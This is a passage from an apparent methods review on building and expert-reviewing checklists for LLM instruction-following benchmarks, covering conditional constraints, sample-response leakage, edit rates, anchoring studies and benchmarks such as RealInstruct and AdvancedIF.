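The main constraint no longer contains an "if", so an ordinary check can test it, in this case a word search. The judge answers the condition question first, and the search result counts only if the answer is yes.

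| Response | Condition | Keyword | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 words | Not met | Not checked | None |
| 150 words, with "paper" | Met | Present | One item satisfied out of one |
| 150 words, without "paper" | Met | Absent | No items satisfied out of one |

In the first row, the item leaves the denominator as well as the numerator. Let $t_{ij}$ be 1 if item $j$ applies to the response to prompt $i$ and 0 if its condition is not met, with $t_{ij} = 1$ for every unconditional item. The constraint success rate becomes

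$$\text{constraint success rate} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} t_{ij}\, r_{ij}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} t_{ij}}$$

Counting untriggered items as satisfied would make scores on agent prompts almost meaningless. A system prompt might have 25 conditional rules for different kinds of request, with five that apply to a given message. A response that broke all five would still score 20/25, or 80%, whereas the formula above gives it zero.

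However, a mistake about the condition now changes which items are scored. If the judge wrongly decides that a condition is not met, the score omits any violation that depends on it. AGENTIF's conversion prompt increases this risk slightly because it always phrases the condition as a question for a language model, even when a program could check the condition by counting words.

Models sometimes misjudge whether a condition applies when they write responses. AGENTIF took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, removed the conditions and reran the prompts. The models then succeeded in more than 30% of cases, which suggests that in those cases they had misjudged the condition rather than the rule. A model acting as a judge has an easier task because it receives the condition as a separate question, but nobody has measured its error rate on these questions in AGENTIF.

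Conditional constraints were also much harder to satisfy than plain ones. The 15 models in the study, from 2024 and early 2025, satisfied between 24.3% and 41.5% of the conditional constraints and between 45.6% and 59.8% of the plain ones. The highest instruction success rate was 27.2%.

### Showing the extractor sample responses

A model that extracts constraints from the prompt alone can miss some, so some methods also show it sample responses. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two approaches. In the method that uses responses, four small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the prompt, with varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then reads their responses, writes a checklist of all the ways a response could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

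The researchers generated both kinds of checklist for InFoBench. They rated 50 of the easy instructions by hand, and GPT-4o rated all 500. In the table, "natural" means the items follow from the instruction.

| Rating (%) | By hand: prompt only | By hand: with responses | GPT-4o: prompt only | GPT-4o: with responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
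| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Chosen as the better checklist | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

Both sets of ratings favor the response-informed checklists overall. But they disagree on which checklists are more comprehensive, although the paper describes the trends as consistent. This disagreement matters because comprehensiveness is the main reason to show the extractor any responses. The large difference in atomicity also nearly disappears in GPT-4o's ratings. The two groups rated different sets of instructions, so we can't tell whether the discrepancies come from the raters or the instructions.

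The response-informed checklists also worked better for training than the prompt-only ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer responses with higher checklist scores. Under IFEval's loose check, its instruction success rate was 75.0% before training, 74.3% after training with prompt-only checklists and 77.3% after training with response-informed ones. On FollowBench, another instruction-following benchmark, the figures were 71.4%, 72.8% and 75.3%. On InFoBench, the two kinds of checklist gave almost the same result.

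In *AutoChecklist*, a software library that implements both approaches, Zhou and Tan (2026) found a small difference the other way. Across 100 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, the prompt-only checklists gave the better response a higher score in 75 pairs and the response-informed checklists in 70, a gap that could easily be chance. Neither experiment compares the checklists item by item with a reference list, so neither shows which method finds more of the user's actual constraints.

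Sample responses can reveal requirements that a reader of the prompt would miss. If a manager asks for a notice about the water and a sample response ends with "[Your name here]", the extractor may add a requirement that the notice contain no unfilled placeholders. The manager never mentioned placeholders, but the requirement belongs on the list because a notice that contains one is not ready to post.

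The samples also contain many features that the user does not care about, and how the extractor treats them depends on its instructions. *QUBRIC* (2026) gives the extractor a stronger and a weaker response and tells it that content common to both is probably essential and should become a critical item. *SibylSense* (2026) does the reverse in a prompt for writing general rubrics from several pairs of responses. It tells the extractor to avoid criteria that both responses in a pair satisfy, because they don't separate good from bad.

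Suppose there are two sample notices about the water. Both have fewer than 80 words and apologize for the inconvenience, but one of them is alarming. Here is what would happen to three possible items under each rule:

| Possible item | Did the manager ask for it? | Under the rule in *QUBRIC* | Under the rule in *SibylSense* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 words | Yes | Included | Left out |
| Not alarming | Yes | Included | Included |
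| Apologizes | No | Included | Left out |

One rule turns a habit of the sample models into a requirement. The other drops a real constraint because the samples happened to meet it, so a tested model that writes 200 words will not be penalized. (QUBRIC would still include the word limit, since it extracts explicit constraints separately.) Dropping the constraint matters little when the aim is to rank those two notices, but it is serious in an evaluation set, where later models will produce responses unlike the samples.

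General standards of quality enter the checklist in the same way. One of the prompts in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* asks how dyspraxia, a disorder of physical coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. Its five checklist items are whether the text explains this, flows logically, covers multiple effects, avoids irrelevant information and is concise. The last four are reasonable when the goal is to train a better model, but in an instruction-following set they would test for things the user did not request.

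Facts can also leak into the constraints if the extractor receives reference material. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a test on medical questions in which the rubric generator could read a background passage for each question. The rubrics listed specific facts and separated correct answers from false ones well. But the passage already contained most of the information needed, and the rubrics did only slightly better than a simple check of whether the passage supported the answer. According to the paper, results would probably be worse without such a passage.

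Some extraction prompts include instructions meant to prevent leaks. *MatrixReward* (2026) shows the extractor four ranked answers but tells it to base every item on the query, avoid unsupported requirements and never mention the answers. *Rubricon* (2026), which can include a reference answer or sample responses, adds that other good responses should still pass. These instructions should remove the most obvious leaks, such as an item that requires a sample's exact phrase. They are less likely to stop the extractor from treating an apology as essential after it has read four notices that contain one. *MatrixReward* also limits the list to three to five items, which is too few for many prompts. The prompt-only extractor of Dash and colleagues usually wrote five to eight.

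*CriticGen* (2026) writes new criteria for every answer it grades, based on the errors that answer might contain. These criteria can give a writer useful feedback, but they cannot support a benchmark because two models that answer the same prompt would be graded on different checklists.

For an evaluation set, it is safest to extract the constraints from the prompt alone and then use sample responses only to suggest additions. If the builder keeps these suggestions in a separate list, a reviewer can check which words in the prompt support each one. The placeholder item would probably pass this check, and the apology item would not.

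### Narrower and wider extraction

Several extraction prompts from 2026 are designed to collect only part of what the user wants. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) begins with constraints that a program can check, such as the language, the punctuation or the use of bold text, and tells the extractor to ignore words like "clear" and "professional". If a prompt contains no such constraint, the extractor returns null instead of a list. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) has a similar restriction. It also keeps an action with several details as one constraint, so its checking function must test all the details at once.

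*DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, extracts only constraints that an evaluator can check using the final answer or a page it cites. If a user wrote "find me a flight under $300, but don't log in to my account", it would extract the price limit but not the login restriction, because an evaluator can't tell from the answer whether the agent logged in.

Restrictions like these make the verdicts more reliable, but an instruction success rate based on the resulting list overstates how often the model did everything the user asked. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids this problem with a prompt that has the extractor list all constraints, explicit and implicit, and separate word counts and formatting rules from requirements about meaning. The builder can then use programs to check the word counts and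 formatting rules while keeping the requirements about meaning in the list.

Another way to extract more constraints is to give the extractor outside information. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written from the query alone were usually sensible but generic. Retrieving relevant domain knowledge first reduced missed and invented criteria but produced more overlapping ones. Rubrics more similar to human-written ones did not always lead to better grading, so similarity alone is a weak test of an extractor.

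Extracting constraints from a conversation also requires deciding whose words count and for how long. Canaverde and colleagues show the extractor only the user's messages. The coding study *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* includes the agent's messages as context but forbids the extractor from taking a constraint that only the agent stated, even if it is sensible engineering practice. This rule is usually right, but it is hard to apply when the agent proposes to keep the old function names and the user replies "sounds good", because the user has accepted a constraint without stating it.

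A user's later message can also cancel an earlier constraint. If someone asks for a formal email and three messages later wants it casual, the checklist for the final response should not include the formal tone. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) treats such expired constraints as checklist errors. In the coding study, when it is unclear whether a constraint still applies, the extractor keeps it but marks it as low confidence so that a person can decide.

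## How experts correct, extend and prune the draft

The reviewer compares the extractor's draft checklist with the prompt and can correct, extend or prune it. Correcting means fixing an item's wording, scope or strength. Extending means adding a constraint the extractor missed. Pruning means deleting an item that the extractor invented, that repeats another item, or that a judge can't check.

Suppose the extractor drafted four items for the notice about the water: whether the response is a notice to the residents, whether it gives the day and hours, whether it is about 80 words long, and whether it apologizes for the inconvenience. The reviewer makes one change of each kind:

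| Operation | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Is it about 80 words long? | Is it under 80 words? | The manager set a maximum, not a target |
| Extend | (no item) | Does it avoid alarming the residents? | The manager asked for this |
| Prune | Does it apologize for the inconvenience? | (deleted) | The manager did not ask for an apology |

A calm 40-word notice without an apology scores 2/4 on the draft checklist, the same as the notice that told residents to fill every container before it was too late. On the reviewed checklist, the calm notice scores 4/4 and the alarming one 3/4.

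### Why each operation needs its own reading

To correct an item, the reviewer finds the words in the prompt that it is based on and compares the two closely, since the error may be as small as "about" in place of "under". *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), which revises a checklist for assessing research papers, gives four rules for rewording items: replace vague terms with observable criteria, ask one question at a time, avoid if-then follow-ups, and ask only about what the text can be expected to report. The rule against if-then follow-ups is hard to apply to instruction following because users include conditions in their prompts.

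To prune the draft, the reviewer has to read the whole prompt before concluding that nothing in it supports an item. The reviewer also has to compare the items with one another to find duplicates.

To extend the draft, the reviewer goes through the prompt sentence by sentence and looks for requirements the checklist omits. A reviewer who reads only the checklist can miss these omissions. One way to catch them is to mark the words in the prompt that support each item, then read whatever remains unmarked. In the manager's request, "don't alarm anyone" would remain unmarked.

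Some review procedures let experts remove bad items but give them no way to add missing ones. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a language model flagged possible faults in items that experts had written, and an expert then chose to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each flagged item. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted to keep or delete each item, and an item stayed if at least two voted to keep it.

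In *EdiTikZ* (2026), six annotators revised 690 model-written descriptions of edits to scientific figures. They added changes the model had omitted, removed those it had made up and corrected those it had misread. The guideline for revising checklists in *IF-RewardBench* likewise prohibits omissions, duplicates and fabrications.

Using several drafts can make extending easier, because a constraint that one model overlooks may appear in another's draft. In *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had three models draft checklists for 1,572 real requests for web applications, and experts merged and validated the results. However, merging can also collect everything that any of the models invented.

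One user in WebCoderBench asks for a minimalist timer that uses two given colors and plays a sound when it finishes. The final checklist also requires functions to set, start, pause and reset the timer. A timer needs a start function to be useful, but this user may not have cared about a pause button. The checklist also lists the sound twice, once as a function and once as content.

### Uncheckable and vague items

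Users sometimes ask for things a judge can't verify. For example, one constraint in Ferraz and colleagues' data requires the text to pass AI detection tools, and a judge can't tell whether it would just by reading it. Deleting such an item makes the verdicts more reliable but leaves part of the request untested. It is better to keep the item on the list and exclude it from the score, so readers can see what the score leaves out.

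A vague item can also catch failures that no specific item covers. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Claude models revised checklists for grading reports. One checklist had an open item about whether the report covered everything it should. Claude Opus deleted this item in nearly every case, calling it "the vague completeness check". The share of unplanned failures that the checklist caught then fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another. Claude Sonnet replaced the open item with a list of the points it expected, which also lowered the share to 25.0%.

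Adding items made another checklist reject most correct reports. It passed 97.2% of them before revision, but after Opus revised it freely, it passed only 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. The revisers in these experiments were models, so the figures don't measure how often people make the same mistakes. Still, before deleting a vague item, a reviewer should work out which failures it would catch and write specific items for those that violate the user's request.

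### RealInstruct

The main documented case of expert review is RealInstruct, a set of real requests that Ferraz and colleagues built. They started from a public collection of ShareGPT conversations, which people had with an AI assistant and then shared. They kept only the user's first message from each conversation and discarded non-English messages. Mistral 7B, a small language model, then removed requests about code and marked which of the remaining requests contained constraints (44%).

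The authors checked a subset of these requests by hand. They rejected requests that had no constraints, made no sense without the rest of the conversation, or included personal or harmful content. A request stayed in the set only if two authors in turn judged it relevant.

The authors found constraints in 30% of the subset and use this figure as an estimate for real requests in general. But their guideline describes the subset as requests that Mistral had already marked. If so, about 70% of the marked requests had no constraints, and a set built without the manual check would have contained many prompts with nothing to grade.

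GPT-4 divided each request into task, context and constraints. The authors reviewed the results for 302 requests, which became the test set. To calibrate, they first all annotated the same 15 requests, discussed their disagreements and chose the best answers as reference standards.

Under the guideline, reviewers should look for constraints that GPT-4 missed, made up or repeated, and split unrelated requirements into separate items. Each item must make sense on its own and be specific enough for a model to judge objectively. Reviewers should edit a draft only if its faults would affect how responses are judged, a rule the guideline calls the "minimal intervention principle".

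The reviewers corrected or rewrote 128 of the 302 drafts (42.4%). This figure counts a draft with one wrong word the same as a draft with four missing constraints, and Ferraz and colleagues don't break it down by operation. The true share of imperfect drafts was higher because the reviewers followed the minimal intervention principle. Some faults probably also survived because the guideline's general example keeps an item that no response can fail, which is that the rap "may" have a catchy chorus.

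The 302 reviewed requests have 1,055 constraints, or 3.5 each. Another 842 requests, whose constraints nobody reviewed, have 2,500, or 3.0 each. If the two groups were alike before the review, the reviewers added or split off about 160 more constraints than they removed. This is weak evidence that additions and splits were more common than removals, because the authors had also removed requests without constraints from the reviewed group, which would raise its average anyway.

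If the same error rate applied to the 842 unreviewed requests, about 357 of them would have faulty constraint lists. Ferraz and colleagues kept these requests out of the test set and used them to develop methods, for example to train a judge. Invented constraints do less harm in development data, because a judge can learn to check whether a response meets a constraint even if no user asked for it.

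### From faulty checklists to faulty items

A 42.4% error rate for checklists corresponds to a much lower rate for single items. Suppose each item has the same probability $p$ of being faulty, and faults occur independently. The probability that a checklist with $n$ items has at least one fault is then

$$P(\text{at least one fault}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 3.5 items per checklist, as in RealInstruct, this gives

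$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.424)^{1/3.5} \approx 0.146$$

so roughly 15% of the items were faulty. The calculation treats a missing constraint as a faulty item and assumes that all checklists are equally long.

The independence assumption matters more. If each of the 128 faulty drafts had exactly one fault, the item error rate would be 128/1,055, or 12%. With two faults in each, it would be 24%. Faults may well cluster, since one misreading of a request can make several items wrong, so 15% is probably too low.

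The same formula shows how quickly small item error rates add up in long checklists:

| Faulty items | 3 items | 7 items | 12 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 11% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 30% | 46% | 64% |
| 15% | 39% | 68% | 86% | 96% |

Agent prompts like those in AGENTIF have about 12 constraints each. If 5% of checklist items are faulty, 46% of 12-item checklists contain at least one error.

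An error rate of 5% is realistic even for finished checklists. In *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, two annotators audited a sample of checklist items and found that over 95% were clear, based on evidence, and free of conflicts and duplicates. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a higher error rate for a benchmark on editing text in images, where an annotator rechecked 156 constraints and found that 9.6% were not real requirements. Both audits covered only existing items, so neither rate includes missing constraints.

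*APEX-Accounting* (2026) gives an example of errors clustering, although its criteria come from experts' worked answers instead of an extractor. Independent experts solved 20 of its tasks from scratch, and their answers conflicted with 3 of the 276 criteria (1.1%), all in the same task. If errors occurred independently at that rate, they would affect about 14% of the tasks, or nearly three of the 20. The sample is small, but a single wrong figure in an accounting answer can easily make several criteria wrong.

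An invented checklist item changes the instruction success rate only if a response fails that item and meets all the others. Suppose 5% of the items are invented and a response has a 20% chance of failing each of them. Each item then has a 1% chance of causing an undeserved failure. With 12 items, 11% of the responses that meet all the real constraints would still fail, which is enough to hide the difference between two good models.

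The formula can also be used to estimate how much a second reviewer helps. Suppose 15% of the draft items are faulty and each reviewer catches 80% of the remaining faults. After one reviewer, 3% of the items are faulty and 31% of twelve-item checklists contain at least one error. After two, the figures are 0.6% and 7%. The second reviewer helps less if they tend to overlook the same faults as the first.

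### Edit rates for each operation

Some newer papers report the edits in more detail. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied rubrics for grading automatic bug fixes at Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each of 50 bugs. One developer edited each draft and explained the edits, and another confirmed them. The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, usually only a little. The median edit affected text equal to 14% of the draft's length.

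Most of the edits were deletions. In 31 rubrics, the developers deleted superfluous requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In 10, they loosened requirements that only the known correct fix could meet, which the extractor had seen. In 9, they removed errors and hallucinations.

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) recorded physicians' edits to rubrics that a language model had written for hospital cases. The model's input included each patient's later treatment. Two orthopedic surgeons reviewed the spine cases, and two family doctors reviewed cases involving obesity.

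| Reviewers | Share of | Corrected | Added | Removed or marked irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (Shi and colleagues) | 50 rubrics | 28% | 6% | 78% |
| Surgeons (Nagar and colleagues) | 1,136 items | 3.4% | 2.7% | 16.9% |
| Family doctors (Nagar and colleagues) | 1,360 items | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |

The developers' percentages refer to whole rubrics and the physicians' to single items, so they aren't comparable in size. But removal was the most common operation in every row. One likely reason is that both extractors had seen an answer, which gave them many details to turn into requirements. An extractor that sees only the prompt may leave out more, and the counts in RealInstruct are weak evidence of this. Reviewers may also have added few items because they seldom looked for missing ones, perhaps due to anchoring.

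The edits in Shi and colleagues' study also raised the judge's agreement with human raters on whether a fix was valid. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.38 with the unedited drafts to 0.57 with the edited rubrics, and the share of valid fixes that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 93%. However, the human raters had also used the edited rubrics, which gave those rubrics an advantage in the comparison.

Other papers give less informative figures. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, annotators revised 44 of 200 instances, but the count doesn't separate corrections, additions and deletions. In *CIFE* (2025), a benchmark of coding instructions, experts rated a sample of constraints from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.87 for atomicity, 4.92 for relevance and 4.82 for objectivity. These ratings don't measure whether any constraints were missing.

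*ExpertLongBench* (2025) reports that, of 49 items GPT-4o wrote for three tasks in law, health and chemistry, 16 were subjective, eight were unsuitable or redundant, and seven were too coarse. A reviewer can reword a subjective item or split a coarse one, but has to delete a redundant one.

### Who counts as an expert

The reviewers in these studies have very different qualifications. Ferraz and colleagues reviewed their own set, and their guideline assumes expert knowledge of language models but not of the subjects that users ask about. *CCTU* used six graduate students in computer science. The reviewers for *EdiTikZ* were four master's students, a doctoral student and an assistant professor. The physicians in Nagar and colleagues' study were all board-certified.

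People who build a benchmark know how its judge works, so they are well placed to notice merged items, items that depend on others, and items that the judge can't check. They also know which requirements they want to test, and may read these into a prompt. Students with a clear guideline can do much of the same work, because most explicit constraints require careful reading more than special knowledge.

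Subject knowledge matters when a requirement depends on facts outside the prompt. Suppose a nurse requests a leaflet on healthy eating for patients who take the blood thinner warfarin, and the draft has an item on whether the leaflet encourages people to eat more leafy greens. A computer science student might well accept this item, but a pharmacist would correct it because leafy greens contain vitamin K, and a sudden increase in vitamin K can weaken the drug's effect.

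But professional qualifications don't guarantee a thorough review. One surgeon in Nagar and colleagues' study made all 30 additions and 33 of the 38 corrections. The other surgeon reviewed about as many cases but corrected only five items and added none. The two family doctors made no corrections or additions. An edit rate therefore depends on the reviewer's habits as well as the quality of the draft.

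Professionals may also add what they consider good practice, even if the user didn't ask for it. Eight of the surgeon's additions require a clinical examination. That requirement is reasonable in a test of clinical reasoning, but an instruction-following set should include it only if the prompt supports it. For specialized prompts, it is probably best for a professional to check the content and someone who knows the judge to check the wording.

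Expert review takes time. In *PPT-Eval*, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) report that six reviewers spent about 150 hours on model-drafted rubrics for 120 PowerPoint tasks, or about 75 minutes per task. These rubrics include scoring code, so an ordinary checklist should take less time. Even *Rubricon*, which automates much of the refinement, recommends that experts always review the result.

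### What a paper should report

A paper should give a separate edit rate for each operation. Let the draft contain $d$ items, of which reviewers correct $c$ and prune $x$, and let them add $a$ new ones. Then

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{c}{d}, \qquad \text{pruning rate} = \frac{x}{d}, \qquad \text{extension rate} = \frac{a}{d - x + a}$$

The correction and pruning rates are shares of the draft, while the extension rate is a share of the final checklist. Suppose reviewers correct 60 of 1,000 draft items, prune 100 and add 90. The correction rate is 6%, the pruning rate is 10%, and the extension rate is 90/990, or 9%. If the final checklists are right, the draft's checklist recall was 91%. If a paper reported only the total of 250 edits, readers could not tell whether the extractor mostly missed constraints or mostly invented them. Splitting a merged item should count as a correction,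 since it adds an item but no new requirement.

The paper should also state how many people reviewed each item, what their qualifications were, and whether later reviewers saw the earlier edits. *CCTU* required two consecutive annotators to approve an instance before its review ended. Ferraz and colleagues mention two reviewers per request for the relevance check but give no number for the constraint review. Separate rates for each reviewer could also show whether one person made nearly all the additions.

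Edit rates describe the draft, however, and readers also need to know how many faults remain after editing. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) notes that its audit measured the defect rate before the defective items were removed, so estimating the rate in the released benchmark would take a fresh sample. Similarly, the 42.4% for RealInstruct is not the error rate of its test set.

Grading responses can expose faults that reviewers missed. Gandhi and colleagues applied their twice-reviewed rubrics to sample solutions for 30 tasks, then fixed the further problems they found. In *TRUEBench* (2025), annotators used four models' responses and a judge's verdicts on them to revise their checklists.

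Finally, builders should release the unedited draft checklists along with the final ones, ideally with a record of the changes. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the exam benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, provides such a record for 1,143 corrected questions, listing which parts changed and what kind of error each change fixed. Other researchers can then calculate the edit rates and grade the same responses with both versions to see whether the review changed the ranking of the models.

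## Reviewing a draft compared with writing a checklist from scratch

Reviewers may add few items because the draft is nearly complete or because they don't notice what it lacks. Edit rates can't show which, because a constraint that both the extractor and the reviewer missed never appears in the record of changes. A better test is whether an expert who edits a draft produces the same checklist they would have written from scratch.

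### Anchoring and missing items

Anchoring is reviewers' tendency to produce a final version closer to the draft than what they would have written from scratch, even if they are free to change everything.

The draft's influence on reviewers should hurt their additions more than their corrections. In the draft for the water notice, anyone who compares the item "about 80 words" with the manager's message can see the wrong word. But nothing in the draft points to the missing item about alarm. To find it, the reviewer has to read the message as if there were no draft, which takes almost as much effort as writing the list from scratch.

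Psychologists observed this tendency to overlook omissions long before language models existed. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, with a branch for "all other problems". People, including experienced garage mechanics, were quite insensitive to what the diagram left out. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not fully allow for the missing branches.

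*FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on extracting procedures from maintenance flowcharts, takes the opposite view, arguing that wrong items are harder to catch than missing ones because they sit among plausible output. This is believable for a flowchart, where each step has its own box and a reviewer can check the boxes one by one against the extracted version. A prompt isn't divided up this way, and the requirement about alarm is only half a sentence. Even *FlowExtract* notes that training helps reviewers less with catching omissions than with rejecting wrong items.

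### Crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much a model's suggestions change people's answers. They collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 online crowdworkers. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as family and friends as a reason to get vaccinated. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

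The control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw GPT-4's suggested labels, as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
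| GPT-4's F1 score when the majority's labels count as correct | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Llama 3.1 70B's F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when crowdworkers saw its plain-text suggestions. The suggestions saved no time, although the groups that saw them also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality. Crowdworkers reported more confidence in their work, but their failure rate on test questions did not change significantly.

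The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Without them, the majority found only four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data. With the plain-text suggestions, it found 19.

Choosing these labels requires interpretation, and the crowdworkers had no special knowledge of the subject. A suggestion has much less room to sway a reviewer on an explicit constraint such as "under 80 words", so the effect on checklists may be smaller for constraints of this kind. However, the crowdworkers could choose from a fixed set of labels that included those GPT-4 had not suggested. A checklist reviewer has no such list of possible constraints, which should make omissions harder to notice. Schroeder and colleagues call for tests of whether experts are less prone to anchoring.

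### Experts who edited a draft

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to read interviews about AI policy in India and list the topics they found, a task that resembles writing a checklist. Two experts received a draft list of 22 topics from GPT-4, and two did not. After each pair merged its lists, the pair with the draft had 12 topics and the other pair had 27. The experts with the draft mostly grouped or removed topics instead of adding new ones.

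Those totals exaggerate the effect of the draft, because the two pairs merged their lists differently. The experts with the draft listed 14 and 12 topics, six of them in common, so they would have had 20 if they had kept everything. The experts without it listed 14 and 21, with eight in common, and kept all 27. Most of the remaining difference comes from one expert's list of 21. With only two people in each pair, nobody can tell whether the draft or the person was responsible.

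All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. In a second stage, each expert assigned these topics to paragraphs of new interviews, with and without GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions raised the experts' agreement with GPT-4 from a kappa of 0.44 to 0.72, and their average speed from 96 to 225 words per minute. So anchoring affects experts too, although unlike the crowdworkers, they worked faster with suggestions.

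Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, came closer to the ideal test because the same people worked with and without a draft. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases. After an hour's break, they edited a model's drafts for the same cases. On ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the physicians' own unaided notes. One physician's edited notes were slightly closer to the unaided notes than to the drafts.

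The physicians' edited notes differed from what they would have written alone, but they were better. Three other physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced. Average completeness scores were 4.03 for the unaided notes, 4.23 for the edited notes and 4.34 for the unedited drafts. Anchoring is therefore not always harmful, because it improves the result when the draft is more complete than the expert's own work would be. Editing also took a median of 32 seconds per note, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing unaided, though the physicians had already worked on every case once.

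One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed these procedures, and the least experienced left them in. Six drafts had omissions, but the physicians omitted the same details in 21 of the 36 corresponding notes they wrote unaided. Song and colleagues checked whether the physicians removed the invented procedures but not whether they restored the missing details, so the study does not measure how well reviewers extend a draft.

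The best evidence for editing a draft comes from medical research. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction done entirely by people with extraction done by Claude and checked by a person, using 63 published studies. The checked extractions captured 89.4% of the relevant data and the human-only ones 86.5%, and checking saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missing data was the most common error with both methods. However, researchers usually decide in advance which data to collect from every study, so a missing value leaves an empty field, while a checklist has no empty fields to show which items are missing.

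Novices may benefit less from a model's help. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 students looked for vague wording, contradictions and other faults in software requirements. With ChatGPT's help, their F1 scores were about 8% lower on average and they were no faster, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Students who began with ChatGPT also improved less from the first session to the second (about 7%, compared with 12% for the others). New reviewers should probably write some checklists unaided before they review drafts.

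### AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints

The alternative is for experts to write the checklist from scratch. For *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote all the prompts and checklists by hand. For multi-turn conversations, an annotator chatted with a language model and then wrote a final message with instructions. The same annotator wrote a checklist of up to 20 items for the response to that message. People then reviewed the checklist in several rounds. The set has 1,645 dialogues and about 12,400 checklist items.

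| Type of dialogue | Dialogues | Average items | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single complex request | 402 | 7.44 | 1.00 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.08 | 7.69 |
| Instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 11.21 |

The main advantage is knowing what the writer intended. Suppose someone asks for a 300-word travel guide, requests several changes, and then adds a section on restaurants. A reviewer who reads the conversation later has to guess whether the 300-word limit still applies, whereas the person who wrote the messages knows.

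The writer may also list requirements that are not in the prompt. For example, an annotator who wanted a formal tone might include it in the checklist without having asked for it. Other people therefore need to check each item against the prompt that the tested model will see.

The method also works only for new prompts, because a builder who starts from logged conversations can't ask the users what they meant. People who write prompts to test instruction following may write requests unlike those of ordinary users.

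As with InFoBench, experts do not always write atomic items. In a sample rubric about hikes in the Ozarks from the same project, a single item requires sections with the trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header.

He and colleagues kept only the prompts on which a model failed to follow the instructions in the final turn. This makes the benchmark harder, but its scores no longer estimate how often models fail on ordinary requests. The filter also tends to retain faulty prompts. Suppose annotators write 1,000 prompts, and 50 of them contain a contradiction that makes every response fail. If the model fails 30% of the other 950, the filter keeps 285 of those and all 50 faulty ones. Unless reviewers catch them, the share of faulty prompts rises from 5% to about 15%.

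The project also measured how closely a model's checklists matched experts' checklists. Llama 4 Maverick had an F1 score of 0.639 before any special training and 0.790 after training on thousands of expert examples. If precision and recall were equal, the model missed 36% of the experts' items before this training and 21% after it. By comparison, the surgeons in Nagar and colleagues' study added only 2.7%. This difference is a reason not to treat a low extension rate as evidence that a draft is complete. It does not prove that the surgeons overlooked anything, because the prompts and models were different and two experts' lists would also differ from each other.

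The annotation company Surge AI supplied the experts for AdvancedIF. In 2026, it released its own benchmark, ComplexConstraints, with 75 expert-written prompts and 1,559 items, or about 21 per prompt. Surge AI sells this kind of annotation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written sets are necessary and that older benchmarks are too easy.

The prompts come from everyday work and include implicit constraints. For example, a restaurant manager who asks for a staff schedule should not have to explain that employees with religious dietary restrictions can't be assigned to prepare pork. An expert who builds such a requirement into a prompt can include it in the checklist, even if an extractor would have missed it.

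Surge reports that top models score under 40%. If a response counts only when it satisfies every item, a model that met 96% of the items would score about 40%, assuming its misses are independent.

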